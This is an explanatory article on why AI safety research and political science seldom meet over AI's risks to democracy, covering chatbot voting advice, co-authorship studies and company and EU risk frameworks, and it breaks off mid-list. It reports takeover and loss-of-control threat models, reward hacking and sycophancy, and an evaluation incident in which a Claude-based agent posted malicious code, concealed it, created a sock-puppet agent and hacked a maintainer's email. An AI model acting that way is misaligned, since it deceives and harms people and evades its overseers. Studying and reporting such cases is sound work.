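# AI safety researchers and political scientists on technology's risks to democracy

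## What AI safety researchers and political scientists study

AI safety researchers study how to prevent severe harm from artificial intelligence (AI), above all from capable systems that act against human intentions or that people misuse. Political scientists study power and government, including elections, public opinion, institutions and relations between states. Both have reason to study how digital technology could damage liberal democracy, in which citizens choose their rulers in competitive elections, and individual rights, the rule of law and independent institutions limit what those rulers can do. The two groups seldom work together, and they tend to look for different things when they study the same software.

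### A chatbot and a ballot

One evening in September 2026, Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in Morgantown, West Virginia, spent hours on his porch going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. According to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), Johnson said he usually votes for Republicans, unless they belong to the Make America Great Again movement. At one point ChatGPT replied that it should not try to manipulate his views or tell him how to vote, but could compare the candidates by criteria he chose. On immigration, it listed several positions of Senator Shelley Moore Capito and gave almost nothing on her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, explaining that less detailed material from Anderson was available.

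The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who wanted to keep a Republican out of the top two places in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than City Council member Nithya Raman. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that chatbots have been getting voting facts wrong as well as recommending candidates.

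The number of people who do this is easy to overstate. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, calls that few. It is a small share, but it would amount to more than 25 million people if people do what they told the pollsters.

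An AI safety researcher who reads Johnson's transcript will want to know whether the model deceives or manipulates him, and whether it stays within the limits its developers set, including when nobody is testing it. Johnson called ChatGPT a "people pleaser", a tendency researchers call sycophancy. They can measure it by asking a model the same question in the voices of users with different opinions.

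Political scientists start by looking beyond individual conversations with a model. They ask who controls it, whether opinions and votes change when many people consult it, and, if so, who can hold the controller to account. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on society at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that AI companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or choose sources, so outsiders can hardly know what biases shape the answers. OpenAI says it monitors ChatGPT for political bias, but this is the company's check on its own product.

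AI safety researchers and political scientists ask different questions, so they can judge the same behaviour differently. ChatGPT's answer about Fetty Anderson contained little information but acknowledged this, so it should pass a test for deception. But if the same thing happens in many races, incumbents with long public records will get fuller answers than their challengers, which could make elections less fair even if every answer is true. Conversely, a model could produce many manipulative answers without changing any votes.

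Why do AI safety researchers and political scientists work apart when both worry about technology's risks to democracy? What does research establish about how AI and older algorithmic systems, such as social media feeds, affect democratic institutions? What have the two groups tried together, and what were the results? The answers depend on what counts as AI safety, which people in the field dispute.

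### From superintelligence to safety institutes

The worry behind AI safety is older than the field. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces it to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that machines would come closer to dominance as they grew more efficient and worked at a higher psychological level. Decades later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky developed this worry into an argument about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at any intellectual work.

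The argument runs roughly as follows. A more capable system can pursue goals for longer without supervision. Nobody knows how to write down everything that people care about, so the goal will leave something out. More resources help reach any goal, so the system has reason to acquire them at people's expense. The result would be loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Bostrom and Yudkowsky regard that as an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

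Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to these two thinkers and to effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good and gives great weight to preventing extinction. Its early members did much of their work on web forums and at independent institutes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes an intellectual ecosystem they built for themselves outside academia.

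In 2016 the subject acquired an engineering form. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and they wrote about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from the poor design of machine learning systems. They thought that one could discuss such accidents without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it led to needless speculation. Their running example is an office cleaning robot:

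- It might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster (a negative side effect).
- If it earns its reward for an environment free of messes, it might disable its own vision so that it finds none (reward hacking).
- It should handle a stray phone differently from a stray candy wrapper, but it cannot ask a person about every object (the problem of scalable oversight).
- While learning, it might try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration).
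- It might clean an office with the harsh materials that worked on a factory floor (distributional shift, a change between the conditions of training and those of use).

In each case people agree, at least on reflection, about what the robot should have done, and the difficulty is getting it to do that. In politics, citizens usually disagree about the goal itself, and much of political science is about how they deal with that disagreement.

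Amodei and colleagues also wrote that systems which only output a recommendation to a human user typically have limited potential to cause harm, compared with machines that control an industrial process. Their example was speech systems, so it would be unfair to read the remark as a judgment about voting advice. Still, a political scientist would be unlikely to rank the risk from recommendations so low, because a great deal of political influence consists of advice. Amodei and colleagues set fairness, privacy and policy aside as related problems, though they spoke warmly of the people who work on them.

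Dario Amodei now runs Anthropic, and large AI companies and government institutes employ AI safety staff. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and state bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. It divides the research into four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after their creation, and preparing society for failures and misuse. Preparing society became a separate area only in 2026, after prevention had failed to stop a growing number of incidents. Much of the technical work is on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend.

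The Singapore group says research on AI policy is outside its scope, but it sorts its priorities into seven areas of interest to policymakers. These include cyberattacks and child safety, but not elections. Sycophancy, the trait that Johnson noticed, appears under mental health and consumer protection.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to politics. Governments commissioned the series at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to it. The report puts influence and manipulation under malicious use, loss of control under malfunctions, and effects on human autonomy under systemic risks. Johnson's evening is hard to place, since nobody misused ChatGPT and it did not malfunction, but autonomy is probably the nearest heading. One of the senior advisers, Helen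 Margetts of Oxford, is a political scientist. But the 2026 edition is narrower than the 2025 edition, concentrating on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaving human rights, fairness and accountability largely to other bodies.

Whether AI safety includes research on threats to democracy depends on what people mean by the term. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) found that people use it in several senses. Some mean any work that prevents or reduces harm from AI, some mean work to prevent catastrophes from future systems, and others mean a branch of safety engineering that uses that field's methods to find hazards and estimate their likelihood. Research on distortions of the democratic process or on private concentrations of power clearly fits the broadest sense, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that people often treat it as marginal or as something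 else.

They favor the widest sense, but concede that even this would mostly exclude questions about power and legitimacy, because a researcher who sets out to reduce a harm has already assumed that the outcome is harmful and measurable. This seems right. Even if a company ran a chatbot that gave every voter accurate and even-handed advice, a political theorist could still ask what right one company has to advise the whole electorate.

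### Political science and the parts of liberal democracy

That question belongs to democratic theory, the study of what democracy is, what makes its decisions legitimate and what it needs to survive. Robert Dahl, a central twentieth-century figure in the field, held that citizens must have an adequate chance to discover what is in their own interest, which he called enlightened understanding. Voters gain some of it when a chatbot leaves them better informed, but not if, as Batista fears, they come away "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world".

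Scholars of political communication study how media, campaigns and conversation change what people know and whom they support. They could conclude very little from Johnson's transcript. To find out whether ChatGPT changed votes, they would compare people who used it with similar people who did not, ideally choosing at random who used it.

Comparative politics is the study of how political systems differ and how democracies arise and break down. Its practitioners see AI in the context of a decline in democracy that began earlier, so they will want to know what AI adds to the existing causes. George and Klaus (2026), in *AI and Democracy*, cite figures from V-Dem, a project that scores countries on many aspects of democracy. By its measure, the level of democracy for the average person in the world had fallen back to its 1985 level by 2024, and autocracies (91) now outnumber democracies (88)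 for the first time in twenty years. Since 2009, more than a decade before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, more people have lived in countries moving towards autocracy than in countries moving away from it. George and Klaus also report that some scholars think older problems, such as the disenfranchisement of voters, remain the greater threat.

Two more branches of political science become relevant once governments themselves use AI. Public administration is the study of how agencies carry out the law and who answers for their mistakes. In a 2024 Ernst & Young survey that George and Klaus cite, 64% of US federal employees said they already used an AI application daily or several times a week. Specialists in international relations study how states compete and cooperate, including whether one government can restrain its AI companies without falling behind rivals that don't restrain theirs.

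People who study democracy have never settled on one definition of it. Some stress direct participation and deliberation, others representation and institutions, and others the social and economic conditions in which citizens live. Liberal democracy is a definition of middling size, which asks for more than voting and for less than a just society. It has five parts:

- Competitive elections, in which voters can remove the people in power. In 2024 a court annulled the first round of Romania's presidential election after reports that a Russian operation had used AI and other digital tools to influence it.
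- Individual rights, such as free speech, free association and privacy, which protect people who oppose the government.
- The rule of law, under which officials and companies must obey the law like everyone else, and independent courts can make them.
- Public debate, in which citizens can find out what is happening and argue about it.
- Accountable administration, meaning that agencies give reasons for their decisions, and that citizens, courts or legislators can get a wrong decision corrected.

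AI already affects most parts of a democracy. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026), the introduction to a 34-chapter handbook on the subject, describes software that selects the news people read and moderates their conversations, and AI that helps governments allocate resources and informs court decisions. A democracy's parts can also fail separately. A government that has taken over the courts will often keep holding elections, so there is probably no single test of whether an AI system is "safe for democracy."

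### AI ethics is a third community

AI ethics is research on fairness, accountability and the present harms of AI. Outsiders often confuse it with AI safety or political science. Its researchers, also known by the abbreviation FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency), come from work on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science. They might ask whether Johnson's chatbot works as well for voters who write in Spanish as for those who write in English.

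In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed it. Researchers who worked on the social harms of AI objected that the letter drew attention to speculative dangers and away from damage the industry was already doing. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, think this dispute between AI safety and AI ethics has become a caricature, but they also find real differences between the two groups. People in AI safety generally expect that developers will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, while people in AI ethics put the chance close to zero for the foreseeable future. The first group also gives priority to protecting the greatest number of people, including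 future generations, and the second to relieving those who bear the heaviest burdens now.

None of this is a dispute with political science, which is a separate field from AI ethics. Both fields are interested in power and accountability, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini list distortions of the democratic process among the topics that interest FAccT scholars. This overlap may lead readers of AI safety papers to confuse the two, since those papers discuss democracy mainly under the heading of ethics. Researchers in AI ethics study AI systems and the people those systems harm, and they publish largely at computing conferences. Political scientists study institutions, most of which existed long before computers, and they have their own departments, journals and standards of evidence.

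Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language technology, and the ethics and safety of AI. They found that safety and ethics researchers mostly co-author papers within their own field. None of the conferences was a political science venue, so the data don't include scholars who write about courts and algorithms for political science journals. The gap between AI safety and political science could be smaller than the one they measured, but it seems more likely to be larger, since safety and ethics researchers at least attend some of the same conferences. Showing that would require a different kind of evidence.

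## Evidence of the separation in co-authorship, funding and risk frameworks

No published study seems to have counted how often AI safety researchers and political scientists write papers together, so the evidence that they work apart is indirect. It comes from studies of co-authorship between neighbouring fields, interviews with funders and researchers, and governments' and AI companies' lists of dangers.

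### Who writes papers with whom

The most detailed study, by Roytburg and Miller, covers AI safety and AI ethics. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 keywords typical of safety research, such as "reward hacking" and "existential risk", and 102 typical of ethics research, such as "algorithmic bias" and "facial recognition". They then used a language model to remove papers mainly about other subjects, which left 6,442.

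They scored each paper by the share of its keyword matches that came from the safety list. A paper with only safety keywords counted as pure safety, one with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and one with both as mixed. Of all the papers, 609 (9.5%) were mixed. Each author's score came from their papers, and the main analysis covers the 4,564 authors who had written at least two papers.

Homophily is the share of collaborations that stay inside one group. Roytburg and Miller put it at 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is the highest because a collaboration across the divide counts against both groups, but only once in the total. By these figures, about 47 of every 100 collaborations link two safety researchers, 36 link two ethics researchers and 17 cross the divide. If researchers had paid no attention to the divide, about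 half would have crossed it.

Some of this separation, however, comes from how the labels work. If two people write a paper on reward hacking, the paper both links them and gives each a safety score, which makes them look alike. Someone who has written only pure safety papers cannot have a co-author who has written only pure ethics papers, because their joint paper would have to be both. Every collaboration across the divide must therefore include somebody who has done some of each, as 51% of the authors in the network have. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels among the authors at random, which rules out luck but does not fix this problem. A fairer test would label each author by the papers they wrote without the collaborator in question. Homophily would probably still be high, though lower than 83.1%.

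They also measured how many steps separate two researchers. Co-authors are one step apart, and a co-author's co-author is two steps away. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher could reach each other, against 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels. The full figures are less tidy than that comparison:

| Steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
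|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, ethics researchers can reach safety researchers slightly more often than each other. At seven steps, the gap between mixed pairs and the average for pairs within each field is too small to distinguish from chance. This looks more like one fairly tight group and one loose group than two closed ones.

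Roytburg and Miller also describe the connection between the fields as extremely fragile, but their evidence for this is weak. In their data, 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers run through the 1% of authors with the most connections. With shuffled labels, 52.9% run through the same authors, so most of this concentration would appear in any network with a few very busy authors. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of the top 1% fell to zero in both the real and the shuffled network. The top 1% of 4,564 authors is only about 46 people, so removing 100 probably leaves hardly any of them.

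Roytburg and Miller's keyword lists have no separate category for political scientists. Neither list contains "democracy" or "elections". The ethics list includes "political polarization", "disinformation" and "surveillance technology", while the safety list includes "AI arms race". A political scientist who presented a paper on deepfakes at one of these conferences would therefore count as an ethics researcher, and one who wrote about arms races would count as a safety researcher. Roytburg and Miller also told the language model to reject papers that merely apply AI to another field, which would exclude much work that uses AI to study politics.

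Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, address the question more directly. (Markus and Gilardi work in the political science department at the University of Zurich.) They collected 101,919 AI papers from 2014 to 2024 from a server where computer scientists post their work, often before peer review. They labeled each author by field, based on earlier publications. Authors with at least 90% of those publications in one broad area, such as the social sciences and humanities, got one label, and the rest got two. They then trained a classifier to identify sentences about ethical values or social problems.

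Teams that included a social scientist or humanist devoted an average of 20.9% of their sentences to ethical and social questions, compared with 7.8% for teams made up only of computer scientists. Yet the share of all sentences on these questions that came from teams with a social scientist or humanist fell from 25.7% in 2014 to 3.8% in 2024. The share from teams of only computer scientists rose from 49.0% to 71.2%.

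So computer scientists took up social questions in growing numbers, mostly without social scientists. The fall to 3.8% somewhat overstates the change. It excludes teams that included both a social scientist and a natural scientist or medical researcher, and Markus and colleagues point out that people who do social science with computational tools may count as computer scientists. The number of joint papers could also have grown while their share fell, if the rest of the field grew faster.

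The bigger limitation is that the category ranges from historians to economists and doesn't show how many were political scientists. The study also excludes political science journals, where much of political scientists' work on AI would appear. It does suggest that political scientists play little part in the technical papers where computer scientists discuss AI's social effects.

### What funders and researchers told the Packard Foundation

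Researchers can also become separated because they have different funders. In 2025 the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, an American grantmaker, commissioned interviews with 40 people who work on AI and democracy or fund such work. Shevin, Born and Kirby published the results in March 2026 as *AI and Democracy: Perspectives from an Emerging Field*.

They found a division between funders who concentrate on nearer-term risks and those who concentrate on longer-term ones, and call the gap "a missing middle". Participants wanted more coordination between funders who agree that AI needs regulation, and advised them to focus more on shared goals and solutions and less on their differences over particular harms. They also wanted to bring together experts who do not usually work together and give them a common vocabulary.

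This advice is sensible for some policies. Agreement was strong on transparency, for example, including about how companies test their models and what data they use. Funders worried about biased welfare decisions and funders worried about loss of control can both support that. But someone still has to decide what companies should test for, and that decision reopens the disagreement over harms.

Shevin, Born and Kirby distinguish two possibilities that help to explain why the separation matters. If AI mainly automates discrimination or monopoly, stronger enforcement of existing civil rights and competition law may be enough. If it makes new kinds of autonomous coordination or mass persuasion possible, governments may need new means of oversight. People who know the existing institutions are better placed to judge the first possibility, and people who know what the models can do are better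 placed to judge the second. Funding the two groups separately makes it harder to find out how far each possibility is true.

The sample limits what one can conclude. About a third of the participants worked for foundations or other funders, and most of the rest came from research centres and advocacy groups, largely American. Ajeya Cotra, whose employer is now called Coefficient Giving, seems to be the only participant from a major funder of AI safety. Erica Chenoweth of Harvard, who studies protest movements, is one of very few political scientists. Nobody on the list came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Shevin, Born and Kirby acknowledge that they interviewed no venture capitalists or "accelerationists", who want AI to develop faster, and only a few people aligned with the Trump administration.

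The interviews are therefore better evidence of how people who fund and defend democracy see the gap than of how AI safety funders see it. The quotations are anonymous, so readers cannot check whether Cotra agreed with the others. The interviews also do not measure how much money each side has or how much of it goes to joint work.

### Where harm to democracy appears in risk frameworks

The participants also wanted standard ways of measuring risk that governments and companies could share. Several existing frameworks have a similar purpose. They focus on the dangers judged to deserve the most attention, and harm to democracy has not consistently been among them.

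An early attempt to put democracy on the AI safety agenda came before the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Alex Read is an associate of the Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD), a British public body that supports democracy in other countries. In *How AI might impact democracy*, Read proposed adding a sixth objective to the summit's five: safeguarding the integrity and security of democratic systems against current and future threats from AI. Read suggested only that democratic leaders could raise the objective on the sidelines and that later events could develop it. WFD (2023) also proposed that the summit call for research on how to protect democratic systems.

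Read argued that AI could damage elections, public debate and trust in government, and that if democracies become weaker, they will also lose the power to control long-term risks from the most advanced AI. AI safety researchers who care only about those long-term risks therefore have a reason to protect democracy now. The argument depends on democratic governments being better at controlling dangerous AI than the governments that would replace them, which is plausible but far from certain.

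Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at that summit, but democracy is not one of its main headings. Roytburg and Miller complained that the January 2025 edition largely neglected bias and fairness, and the narrower 2026 edition gave them even less attention. The narrower scope is defensible, since a report that covered every harm would be too long for the ministers it is meant for. But an official who reads only this report will learn much more about political manipulation than about who is responsible for an unfair decision.

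#### The EU code of practice

European law mentions democracy more explicitly. The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many different tasks. Companies must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of the most capable ones. The Act's preamble lists negative effects on democratic processes as an example of these risks, alongside major accidents and disruption of critical sectors.

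*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) offered officials a broad list of risks. It reviewed 86 documents, selected from 1,781, and sorted the risks they described into thirteen categories, including democracy, information and the concentration of power. Democracy got its own category even though the search relied on phrases such as "catastrophic risk" and "societal harm", and so would have missed a political scientist who wrote about AI in elections without using that language.

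The list became much shorter in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show they comply with the Act. The Commission appointed independent AI experts to lead the drafting of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*. During the drafting, critics objected that the code should not narrow the systemic risks of these models further by severity, because the Act already treats them as significant.

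The final version has both a broad list and a narrow one. As ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, explains, companies start from general types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights and to society. They must then give particular attention to four categories:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

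Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. According to the definition, the capabilities involved "could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights".

In *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025), the European Partnership for Democracy welcomes this wording but calls it too vague to act on. The organisation wanted the code to name concrete threats, such as synthetic phone calls that discourage people from voting, forged election records, and public agencies that use AI without explaining how. It also wanted a separate category for civic discourse and elections, like the one in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It reads the code as mentioning risks to democracy only under manipulation. This seems a little too harsh, because according to ALLAI the examples for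 the general list include harms to democratic processes. But a company has more freedom to decide that a risk on the general list doesn't apply to its model.

The legal definition of systemic risk narrows the scope further, covering only risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations, and they urged the Commission to apply them only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. This makes sense for biological weapons, where the most capable model is likely to be the most dangerous. It suits elections less well, because someone can fake a candidate's voice with a cheap model that is far from the frontier.

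Who took part may also have affected the result. The European Partnership for Democracy found that civil society organisations made up 11% of participants in the drafting, and industry nearly half. Short deadlines made it harder for small organisations to contribute. It is unclear from these figures whether a different mix of participants would have produced a different list. Meta then declined to sign the code.

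#### OpenAI and the persuasion category

OpenAI has changed how it treats persuasion twice in less than three years. In December 2023 it published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it watches for severe risks from its models. Persuasion was one of four tracked categories, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. Each had a scale from low to critical.

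Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories of risk, and persuasion is not among them. Persuasion is also absent from the framework's research categories, which cover possible severe dangers that do not yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out the change in how the framework treats persuasion, though others praised the framework for its clearer risk categories.

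OpenAI still addresses persuasion, but now through a rule against campaigning, which restricts what customers may do with a model however persuasive it is. A tracked category, by contrast, commits the company to grading how persuasive the model is.

In May 2026, OpenAI brought persuasion back under the name "harmful manipulation" in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under the EU code and a California law on frontier AI. The framework covers the same four risks as the EU code, and its definition of harmful manipulation mentions election interference and campaigns to "undermine democratic processes". OpenAI seems to have made this change because of regulation, after critics failed to bring it about in 2025.

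OpenAI still does little about the risk of manipulation. For the other three categories, it estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and it describes three tiers of rising capability. It does neither yet for manipulation, and it calls its approach "exploratory". Its examples of severe harm are more than 50 deaths, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. These don't help much either, because the harm from a distorted election would usually be hard to express in deaths or dollars.

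OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits this risk better than testing before release. The argument has some merit, because whether an influence campaign works depends on its audience, its accounts and what its opponents are saying, and a laboratory test can reproduce little of that. Many political scientists would agree that the effects have to be studied in real politics. But if the company does the monitoring, it holds most of the evidence, and outsiders have to rely on what it chooses to publish.

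The older framework also remains in force, and OpenAI (2026) calls it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was preparing another version in August 2026 after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during cybersecurity tests, an incident unrelated to elections.

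#### Google DeepMind and "social defenses"

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework after first publishing the framework in May 2024. The framework sets critical capability levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. In the April 2026 version, a model reaches the level for manipulation if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind (2026) tests for this in experiments that measure human participants' attitudes before and after.

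Google has a threshold for manipulation, which it labels exploratory, while OpenAI has none. The definition does not mention elections or government, so whether it covers them depends on which contexts Google counts as high-stakes. The April version of Google's framework added lower warning levels, at which a model might do significant but less than severe harm. Google set these levels for biological and similar weapons and for models that could undermine human control, but not for manipulation.

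Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends only moderate security for models that reach the manipulation level, on the grounds that harm from manipulation would develop more slowly than other harms and that society has workable "social defenses" against large-scale misuse. A political scientist would want to know what these defenses are. Presumably they include a free press, independent courts, election authorities and parties that watch each other. Testing a model cannot show whether these institutions are strong enough, and the case for moderate security is weaker in countries where they are in decline.

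These frameworks do not easily cover cases where nobody is trying to manipulate anyone. The EU and OpenAI definitions refer to "strategic distortion", and Google's covers deliberate misuse. When ChatGPT gave Adam Johnson a full account of an incumbent senator and almost nothing about her challenger, there was no strategy behind it. A separate part of the AI Act treats some election software as high-risk, but only if it is "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election", which would probably exclude a general chatbot as well.

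The frameworks also have difficulty accounting for effects that add up. They rely mostly on model-level evaluation, which tests the outputs of one AI model. System-level evaluation would test the combined effect of many uses on an institution or a society. (OpenAI uses "system level" much more narrowly, to describe safeguards such as monitoring its own products.) Google may consider what competitors already offer when deciding whether a release is acceptable. If their models are just as capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. This is reasonable for a single company deciding about a single model, but every other company can make the same calculation, and voters will be using all of their models at once.

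## Why AI safety researchers seldom work on democracy

Five things seem to keep AI safety researchers away from democracy: a belief that loss of control is more urgent, a preference for problems they can measure, the field's origins in effective altruism, the way it recruits and pays people, and a fear of party politics. Most of these are fairly easy to document, but it is much harder to show how much research on democracy they prevented, because no survey seems to have asked researchers why they chose their topics. The sense of urgency about loss of control grew in 2026, while the avoidance of public politics weakened a good deal.

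### If AI may soon escape control

Paul Christiano argued for urgency over three evenings of public lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, later headed the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. As Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*, he began by saying that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. By this he meant that AI systems would "call the shots", and that Donald Trump could no more stop them than an ordinary citizen could stop the US military. If development continues as fast as possible, he thinks the odds are "something like a coin flip".

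A week later, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than 1%. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down.

An AI safety researcher who believes this can make a simple case against studying elections. A good study of how chatbots affect voters can take years to run and publish, and by then voters may no longer be able to choose their government. Alignment research would protect elections along with everything else if it succeeded, but work on elections wouldn't make AI models any more aligned. Christiano thinks a takeover would end human "self-determination" even if people survived it, so he could fairly say that he already works on the largest threat to democracy.

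Some testimony suggests that urgency affects what researchers do. Jacob Hilton, who used to work at OpenAI, told Transformer that someone who expects human-level AI within two years might feel there is no time to stand around writing. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) adds that the community has long worried that addressing the public's everyday concerns would draw attention away from existential risk. Neither statement is about democracy, but researchers who feel they have no time to write up their own experiments would probably not find time for comparative politics.

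Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, has a less flattering explanation. The introduction to a podcast interview, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency*, says that in Ahmed's view the community is "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency". The belief may spread this way and still be true. Some of the evidence for it now comes from incidents. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts one that Christiano described in Toronto. During a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent built on Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the person who maintained the code got in the way, the agent tried to hide what it had done, created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request, and hacked the maintainer's email. This one case is some evidence for the belief, but it cannot support a figure such as 10%.

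The argument has a gap, though, because Christiano's hopes depend on institutions. He wants governments to slow AI development, and he told Patel that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough for anyone to notice in time that things are going wrong. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can keep thieves out. He thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to it, though he admits that few people share his view. These proposals raise questions for political scientists: how rivals come to agree, how a legislature acts within months, and who checks that everybody keeps their word. Urgency is a good reason to leave slow studies of voters to other people, but not to neglect research on how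 governments could act quickly within legal limits.

Individual researchers can still defend themselves by arguing that skills don't transfer easily. Someone who can find hidden behaviour in a neural network would probably make a mediocre political scientist. But this doesn't explain why the field has hired so few people with other training. Fear of an imminent takeover can't explain how the separation began either, because Amodei and colleagues had already set policy aside in 2016, in a paper that deliberately avoided talk of superintelligence.

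### A preference for measurable problems

A benchmark is a standard test that gives every model a score. With one, a young researcher can show within a few weeks that a new method raises the score, and others can check the result. No similar test exists for whether AI has made governments less accountable. The evidence comes from a limited number of countries over many years, and scholars disagree about what accountability is. If employers and funders reward quick, checkable results, researchers will gradually move towards work that has benchmarks, even if no one has decided that democracy is unimportant.

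In *Existential security*, Hobson (2023) describes a similar tendency in existential risk studies, an academic field that supplied many of AI safety's ideas. Hobson calls it "objectivism", roughly the habit of treating dangers as facts independent of politics, and attributes it to the field's roots in positivism and its "relative non-engagement with sociology, social theory" and critical work on security. Hobson also credits the field with a stated commitment to interdisciplinary dialogue. Nathan Sears, an international relations scholar, joined that dialogue.

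Such an approach can miss a society's vulnerabilities, as Cremer and Kemp (2021) point out in *Democratising Risk*. Both worked inside the field, Carla Zoe Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They observe that most books on existential risk go through a list of hazards, such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Researchers who study climate change and disasters also assess how vulnerable a society is, how exposed it is, and what harm its response might do. A list of hazards will not include an election authority that nobody trusts, for example, even though this vulnerability makes the hazards worse.

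Peer reviewers may reinforce the preference. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf edited a 2024 journal issue on AI and power, partly for papers that had struggled to get published elsewhere. Metcalf told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that many earlier reviewers had in effect advised against naming power. These are the recollections of editors who sympathised with the authors. Burrell also places this work close to AI ethics, so the editors' experience is evidence about computer science in general more than about AI safety.

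Other evidence, however, suggests that AI safety researchers are not obsessed with test scores. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 experts, among other things, what mistakes the AI safety community had made. According to Transformer, their biggest complaints were insularity and "overly theoretical argumentation".

So the effect of method is the most conjectural of the five. A preference for problems with benchmarks is also defensible, since a benchmark can show a researcher that an idea has failed, and someone writing an essay on the future of the state rarely gets that chance. Engineers who work on democracy often like mini-publics, randomly selected groups of citizens who discuss an issue, perhaps because the procedure can be specified and repeated. The preference for measurable problems may be weakening. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026)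 discusses AI's danger to people's collective ability to form accurate beliefs, a subject with no single benchmark. Its 30 authors include Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, and the political scientist Jean-François Godbout.

### Expected value and the question of who decides

Cremer and Kemp's main target was a set of beliefs that they call the techno-utopian approach. It has three parts:

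- transhumanism, which values the exploration of enhanced or digital forms of life that could be far better than ours
- total utilitarianism, which holds that the best outcome is the one with the most well-being, added up over everyone who ever lives
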